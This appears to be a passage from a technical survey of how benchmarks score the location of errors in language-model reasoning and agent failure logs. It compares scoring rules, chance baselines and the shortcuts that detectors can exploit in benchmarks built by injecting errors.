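| PRO | 93.3% | 74.0% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 47.0% |

On ProcessBench, PRO beat GoV by only 0.6 points. Across the four models combined, it located 18 more errors but rejected 15 more sound solutions, and with Qwen2.5-32B it scored slightly lower than GoV. This lead is too small to show that PRO is better on this kind of problem.

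The medical result is stronger. PRO beats GoV with every model, by 2 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 19 points (Llama-3.3-70B). But it also rejects more of the sound reasoning, so its average lead in joint balanced accuracy is under two points. The trade raises joint F1 because L is so low to begin with.

Injecting errors makes the recorded location certain, but it doesn't settle which objections are fair. In one case, the question is what damages the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. The recorded error is in step 2, which commits to a cause too early. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. PRO flags step 2 and GoV flags step 5. Wang and colleagues treat step 5 as a consequence of step 2, but it is hard to see how committing to a cause too early would lead to the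 wrong substance, so GoV's objection seems reasonable.

This case also shows a limit of the outgoing check, which covers only the next step. Step 3 is still consistent with step 2, so there is little for the check to detect. Wang and colleagues attribute PRO's success here to the rewriting and the final choice among candidates.

Their ablation, which removed parts of PRO, supports that explanation. With Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench, the full version of PRO had a joint F1 of 79.1%. Removing the final choice among candidates lowered the score to 57.8%, which was worse than the 68.6% it scored when the outgoing checks and the splitting were removed as well. Exposure alone was therefore a poor guide to the origin. The outgoing checks did help in combination with the other parts, since removing only the checks lowered the score to 69.3%.

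The best evidence that PRO helps with errors that spread comes from Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.3-70B on an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable size. PRO scored one point lower than GoV on the smallest puzzles (98.4% vs. 99.4%) but about ten points higher on the largest (56.5% vs. 46.6%).

### Are steps built on an error also wrong?

When a score includes steps after the first error, it depends on the rule annotators used to label those steps. Hard2Verify counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Pandit and colleagues took this rule from mathematics competitions, where full marks require the entire solution to be correct.

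Mukherjee and colleagues instead separate two kinds of error. A *native error* is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid on its own but relies on a wrong earlier step. In the notebook solution, step 3 is a native error and steps 4 and 5 are accumulation errors.

To separate errors that begin in a step from those inherited from earlier steps, a model first lists each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. It then checks the step for errors of its own (native errors), using only those premises to judge the logic. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any otherwise valid step that relies on a wrong one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that checking steps against their premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 points. The method depends on finding the right premises,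 because a valid step can look unsupported if one is missing.

The strict rule suits a grader deciding whether a proof deserves full marks. Separating the two kinds of error is more useful for repair, since fixing the discount in step 3 makes it clear how to redo steps 4 and 5. The choice also has a large effect on step-level scores. Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps but only 158 flawed solutions, so about 80% of the wrong steps come after a first error. These include both new mistakes and consequences of earlier ones, which count the same in the step-level score.

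### Giving credit for every step

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, score a detector's label for every step. Their benchmark has 6,216 solutions, most of which GPT-4o made by putting errors into correct ones. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. The score combines two ordinary F1 scores, based on precision and recall:

PRMScore = w₁ · F1(wrong steps) + w₂ · F1(right steps)

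Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, and weights of one half each reproduce their published scores. A detector that flags an error late can still score well if it labels most of the other steps correctly.

The score's stated chance level is also misleading. Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50 and conclude that some models do worse. But with so few wrong steps, flipping a coin for each step would score about 43, and marking every step correct would score about 46. The lowest overall score in their results, Math-Shepherd's 47.0, is above both.

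The labels can be debatable. One problem calls for simplifying a product of sines, but the solution introduces the formula for a sum of sines at step 8. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, even though the formula in step 9 is correct and step 14 is right that it doesn't help. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepted steps 9 and 14 and lost credit for both.

### Larger sections and wider margins

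Long reasoning can contain hundreds of small steps, many of which add little. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, therefore had GPT-4 group steps into sections, each covering one subtask. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 solutions with an average of 16 sections, and annotators marked every section that contained an error. For each solution, the score is

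F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged sections that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong sections that the detector flags. He and colleagues average this over all solutions. It forgives naming the wrong step within the right section. Even so, the best detector they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, scored only 40.8%.

For PRMs, they also report a more forgiving score. If E is the set of wrong sections and Sₖ is the set of the k sections that the PRM rates lowest, then

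HitRate@k = |Sₖ ∩ E| / min(k, |E|).

For this score, the PRM only has to rank the sections, not determine whether any of them is wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.2% at k = 1 and 83.1% at k = 5. Much of that rise comes from having more guesses. If one of 16 sections is wrong, a random ranking would score 6% at k = 1 and 31% at k = 5.

Another option is to accept any location within a margin d of the recorded one:

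|named location − recorded location| ≤ d.

*OPV* reported such a score with a margin of one step in either direction. On a ten-step solution, this margin raises a random guess's chance of being counted correct from 10% to 28%.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how allowing a wider margin, in tokens, affects error-location scores. They changed one number or operator in correct solutions and treated the point where a reward model's score dropped most sharply as the predicted error location. With a Llama-3.1-8B reward model, 65.8% of predictions fell within one token of the change and 80.6% within seven. But the chance level rose from about 12% to 33%, so the lead over chance shrank. Their best result, 86.1%, came from a version that scores blocks of 15 tokens, where the chance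 level was about 56%.

### The equation example under each rule

The table gives scores for the careful detector, which rejects step 4, and a careless one, which wrongly rejects the factoring in step 2. The recorded first error is step 3. When every step after the first error also counts as wrong, each detector is likewise treated as rejecting every step after the first one it rejects. Only step 3 is wrong if each step is judged on its own, and each detector then rejects a single step. The section score also judges each step on its own, and it groups the solution into steps 1–2, 3–4 and 5.

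| Scoring rule | Careful detector (step 4) | Careless detector (step 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| PRMScore, later steps also wrong | 80% | 76% |
| PRMScore, each step on its own | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Section F1 | 100% | 0% |
| Within one step | 100% | 100% |

The careful detector scores 80%. The recorded wrong steps are 3, 4 and 5, and it rejects only 4 and 5. Its precision on wrong steps is therefore 100% and its recall is two thirds, which gives an F1 of 80%. On right steps, its precision is two thirds and its recall is 100%, so the F1 is also 80%.

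The same objection to step 4 can therefore score anything from 0% to 100%. Only the section score clearly separates the two detectors, because steps 3 and 4 happen to share a section. If a section boundary fell between them, both detectors would score zero. A wider margin gives the careful and careless detectors equal credit. To tell the detectors apart reliably, a grader would have to read their explanations, as in FindTheFlaws.

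### Confirming a location is easier than finding one

Current models can have a high rate of agreement and still choose different first errors. In November 2026, *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave an updated figure for the audit in which GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of 48 error locations from GPT-6 Astra. Weighting the four groups in the sample by their size among all 3,197 locations gives a rate of 90.2%. With only 48 cases, the unweighted rate has a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 94%.

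GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed that each location contained a real error, but did not confirm that it was the first error in the solution. GPT-6 Astra was instructed to report every uncorrected error, including those that followed from earlier ones. It was also told that each solution was wrong, so the audit doesn't measure false alarms on sound solutions.

Confirming an error takes one yes-or-no judgment about a proposed step, whereas finding it independently means searching the whole solution and choosing the same step from several that may be defensible. GPT-6 Astra had also proposed all 48 locations in the sample, so a checker that agreed with everything would have confirmed every one. In the equation example, a model that would have chosen step 4 could easily confirm step 3, and the two models would then count as agreeing.

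## Agent failure logs: locations that can be predicted without understanding

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as searching, running code or sending messages, and leaves a log of what it did. *Failure attribution* means reading the log of a failed task and naming the step that caused the failure. In one log from a text game, an agent has to find a book and put it on a sofa. At step 7 it notes that a drawer is empty. At step 8 it heads for the sofa as if it had found the book, so the right answer is step 8.

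Every log records a failure, so there is no verdict to score. The score is just L, the share of logs for which the detector identifies the labelled step. A rule that uses nothing from the log's content can still score well if the labels follow a pattern.

### Which step caused the failure?

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The 126 "algorithm-generated" logs average about 9 steps, and the 58 "hand-crafted" logs average about 52.

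Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, set out the definition that Who&When uses. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the agents continue from there. If the task now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The label is the earliest one:

t* = min{t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success}.

This differs from the first error in a mathematical solution, because an agent can make a mistake that doesn't affect the outcome. The definition also leaves some doubt, because the agents act afresh after the correction and a rerun could succeed by luck.

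Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step. When Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o on the hand-crafted logs, it named the right agent in 50.0% of them and the right step in 17.2%. On the algorithm-generated logs, the figures were 42.9% and 30.2%. A crude text rule based on error messages, repetition and drift from the task also named the right step in 17.2% of the hand-crafted logs, and it named the right agent in 65.5%. A good score for naming agents is therefore weak evidence that a detector understood the failure.

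A fixed guess can also match some published step scores. On the algorithm-generated logs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the best method in the original benchmark paper. On the hand-crafted logs, always naming the ninth step is right 13.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the original best. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a method that reads the logs should score well above one that doesn't. Later systems do score well above these guesses. For example, RAFFLES reached 51.6% on the algorithm-generated logs, and ReCast reached 33.3% on the hand-crafted ones.

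A labelling convention can make position even more informative. Naagarajan and Streif also studied customer-service agents, which often fail by giving up. In those failures no single action makes the goal unreachable, so the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up. Always choosing the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of the failures by agents built on Llama models. But in the 38 failures where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step, the best position rule scored 44.2%, about the same as random guessing, which scored 42.5% because these runs are short.

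The convention also made a language-model judge look worse than it was. Mistral-Small-24B scored 41% on one group of airline tasks, and 85% once the prompt explained the convention.

### What the label audit tested

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether simple predictors could recover the labels of three newer benchmarks from only part of each log:

- *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed logs. Its makers replayed a successful run up to some step, injected an error there and let the run continue. The injected step is the label. Xu and Gao used 6,257 text logs from eight agent systems and 916 logs from two video systems.
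- AFTraj, introduced in *AgentForesight* (2026), mixes injected errors with natural ones that agents made by themselves. Its test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures.
- *Aegis* (2025) injects errors into successful runs by teams of agents and asks which agents were at fault. The audit covers 600 conversations.

The main predictor was a word classifier. It learns a weight for each word and word pair from labelled logs of other tasks, scores each step using only the words in that step, and picks the step with the highest score. It therefore cannot detect when one step contradicts another.

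Two of the text systems in Who&When Pro record the agent's reasoning at each step. ALFAgent plays the text game with the book, and smolagents is a system whose agents write code. The table shows how often each predictor named the labelled step, with GPT-4.1's score on the same logs where Xu and Gao tested it:

| Logs | What the predictor used | Predictor | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFAgent (311) | Words of one step's reasoning | 100% | 58.8% |
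| ALFAgent | Last step that contains any reasoning | 99.7% | 58.8% |
| ALFAgent | Words of one step, without its reasoning | 21.2% | 58.8% |
| ALFAgent | Position only | 0.6% | 58.8% |
| smolagents (3,276) | Words of one step's reasoning | 95.2% | – |
| smolagents | Position only (final step) | 52.1% | – |
| AFTraj (163) | Words of one step | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| AFTraj | Position only (fourth step) | 25.8% | 50.3% |

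The final-step rule does well on smolagents because just over half of the errors in those logs are at the final step. The word classifier also finds earlier errors. It found the error in 90.8% of the 1,569 smolagents logs where it came before the final step, while the final-step rule by definition found none of these.

### How injected errors left traces

The 99.7% result on ALFAgent comes from how the errors were injected. An instruction was added to the agent's prompt at one step, and the run was then resumed. In ALFAgent the resumed steps contain no reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is almost always the injected error. The only exception among the 311 logs has no reasoning at any step. None of the other text systems shows this pattern.

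The wording of the faulty step also helps predict its location. In 53 ALFAgent logs, the injected mistake was a pointless loop, and in 46 of them the reasoning at that step opened with the words "Repetitive loop". The classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after Xu and Gao deleted such stock phrases. Its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

This wording is less clearly an artifact. In another ALFAgent log, an agent that has to put a cellphone in a desk argues that a CD is similar enough to use instead. A careful reader could spot that mistake from the step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate text that states a mistake plainly from text that carries traces of the injection. The book example is more suspicious, because the evidence against step 8 is in step 7, and the classifier chose step 8 without using step 7. In either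 case, a high score on these logs doesn't show that a detector compared the steps.

### Did the judges use the shortcuts?

Xu and Gao tested this by moving the point where ALFAgent's reasoning stops. Another model wrote plausible reasoning for every later step that had none, so the reasoning now ran to the end of the log. The error stayed where it was. They also trained two small Qwen models on ALFAgent's labels, with two training runs each, and tested them on logs of other tasks:

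| Detector | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 100%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Word classifier | 100% | 91.0% |

The untrained judges lost little, and none of the 361 correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to the new last step with reasoning. Rewording the faulty step didn't noticeably change their scores, but removing the reasoning lowered both to 15.1%. Their mistakes look more like the confusion between where an error begins and where it shows, since GPT-4.1 named a later step in 87 of its 128 wrong answers.

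The trained models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. Both beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on the original logs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model would have ranked among the best on a leaderboard, but it was almost always wrong when reasoning was added after the error.

Other trained detectors could have the same problem. Jin and colleagues report that ReCast, a detector trained on a language model's internal states, scores 91.4% on Who&When Pro and 84.1% on AFTraj after training on other logs from the same benchmark. It scores 45.4% and 33.3% on Who&When after training on a separate dataset. ReCast may have learned traces of the injection methods used in Who&When Pro and AFTraj, but Who&When may also be harder, and the training data differ.

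Their comparison on Who&When Pro also lacks an important baseline. It includes random guessing (25.7%) and always naming the first step (7.4%), but not always naming the last. Xu and Gao found that a rule that picks the last step for some agent systems and the second-to-last for others is right in 51.4% of the text logs. On the roughly one-fifth of these logs that Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33.3% when it read each log in one go, which is better than random guessing but probably far worse than the position rule. It scored 63.6% when it checked the steps one at a time.

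### Natural errors change the ranking

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie on AFTraj, with 82 of 163 failures each, but only 36 of those are the same failures. Splitting the results by the source of the error shows why. "Probe" is a trained classifier that reads the internal state of Qwen3-8B:

| Detector | Natural (55) | Injected (108) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
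| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |

Both trained classifiers do much better on injected errors, and the ranking depends on what share of the benchmark's failures are injected. Probe scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro only if that share is above 63.0%, and in the test set it is 66.3%.

The subject matter may explain part of this, because all the coding failures are injected and most natural failures come from agentic tasks, in which the agent acts in an environment. Among the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors is only 12.5 points, down from 46, and could be due to chance. The same doubt applies to *AgentForesight*'s results. Its trained model has its largest leads in mathematics and coding, where 86 of the 95 test failures are injected. But it also beat GPT-4.1 by almost 20 points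 on Who&When, so it must have learned something that generalizes.

Natural errors can also be located through shortcuts. In a separate test on 468 agentic failures, Xu and Gao trained one classifier on the words of each step and another on its structure, meaning who produced it, its position and length, and whether it contained certain markers. On injected errors, the word classifier found 64.2% and the structure classifier 44.6%. On natural errors, the word classifier found 58.1% and the structure classifier 63.1%, even though the latter used almost none of the text. Benchmarks of natural errors therefore need simple baselines too.

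### Checks for a location benchmark

These results support a few inexpensive checks, most of which need only the labels that a benchmark already has.

Position-only baselines guess the same position for the error in every log. The rules to test are the first, middle and last steps, and every fixed step number. Choosing the best rule on one half of the logs and scoring it on the other keeps the baseline from benefiting from hindsight. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much more accurate a detector is than such a rule, instead of its raw accuracy.

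A useful text-only baseline is a word classifier that sees one step at a time and is tested on tasks it wasn't trained on. If it matches the best detectors, the benchmark scores aren't evidence that those detectors compare steps.

Detectors need separate scores for errors at the final step and errors at earlier steps, and both scores matter. On the video system EVA, GPT-4.1 scored 53.6%, while always naming the final step scored 53.5%. GPT-4.1 named the final step in 744 of the 748 logs and found only 2 of the 348 earlier errors. On the other video system, DeepVideoDiscovery, it found 27 of the 45 earlier errors but missed 39 of the 123 at the final step. It therefore got 12 fewer of the 168 logs right than the final-step rule, a difference of 7.1 percentage points.

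**Separate scores for natural errors.** A single average can hide opposite strengths, as it does on AFTraj.

When a baseline finds a shortcut, a trained detector can be tested on logs edited to move the shortcut but leave the error in place. A drop in accuracy suggests that the detector relied on the shortcut. This was the only test that revealed such reliance in the trained Qwen models.

The metric needs checking too. On *Aegis*, blaming every agent gets an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. If the detector has to name exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

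AFTraj's test set also has 169 runs without an error, which the audit's accuracy figures exclude. Including them would make it possible to calculate joint F1 and to penalize detectors that flag a step in every run.

### Does this apply to mathematics?

The position shortcut works only weakly on ProcessBench. First errors cluster early there, but ordinary language models clearly beat the best position rules. Naagarajan and Streif's text rule finds only 17% to 22% of the errors there.

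There is also less reason to expect traces in the text. The errors in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are natural, and people labelled them.

Still, neither audit trained a one-step word classifier on human-labelled mathematics, so these results can't rule out such cues. The closest test, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), found that removing the question changed reward models' overall scores relatively little, but it did not examine error locations. Success on partial input is also not always a shortcut in mathematics, because some errors, such as calculating 10% of $60 as $10, can be recognised without the question.

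Mathematics benchmarks with injected errors are more vulnerable to detectors that locate errors without understanding the reasoning. In PRMBench and C2-Faith, a language model wrote the faulty steps, so their style may differ from that of the surrounding steps. C2-Faith also always places the error at a middle step, so position alone narrows down where it could be. A detector trained on errors made in the same way could learn either pattern.
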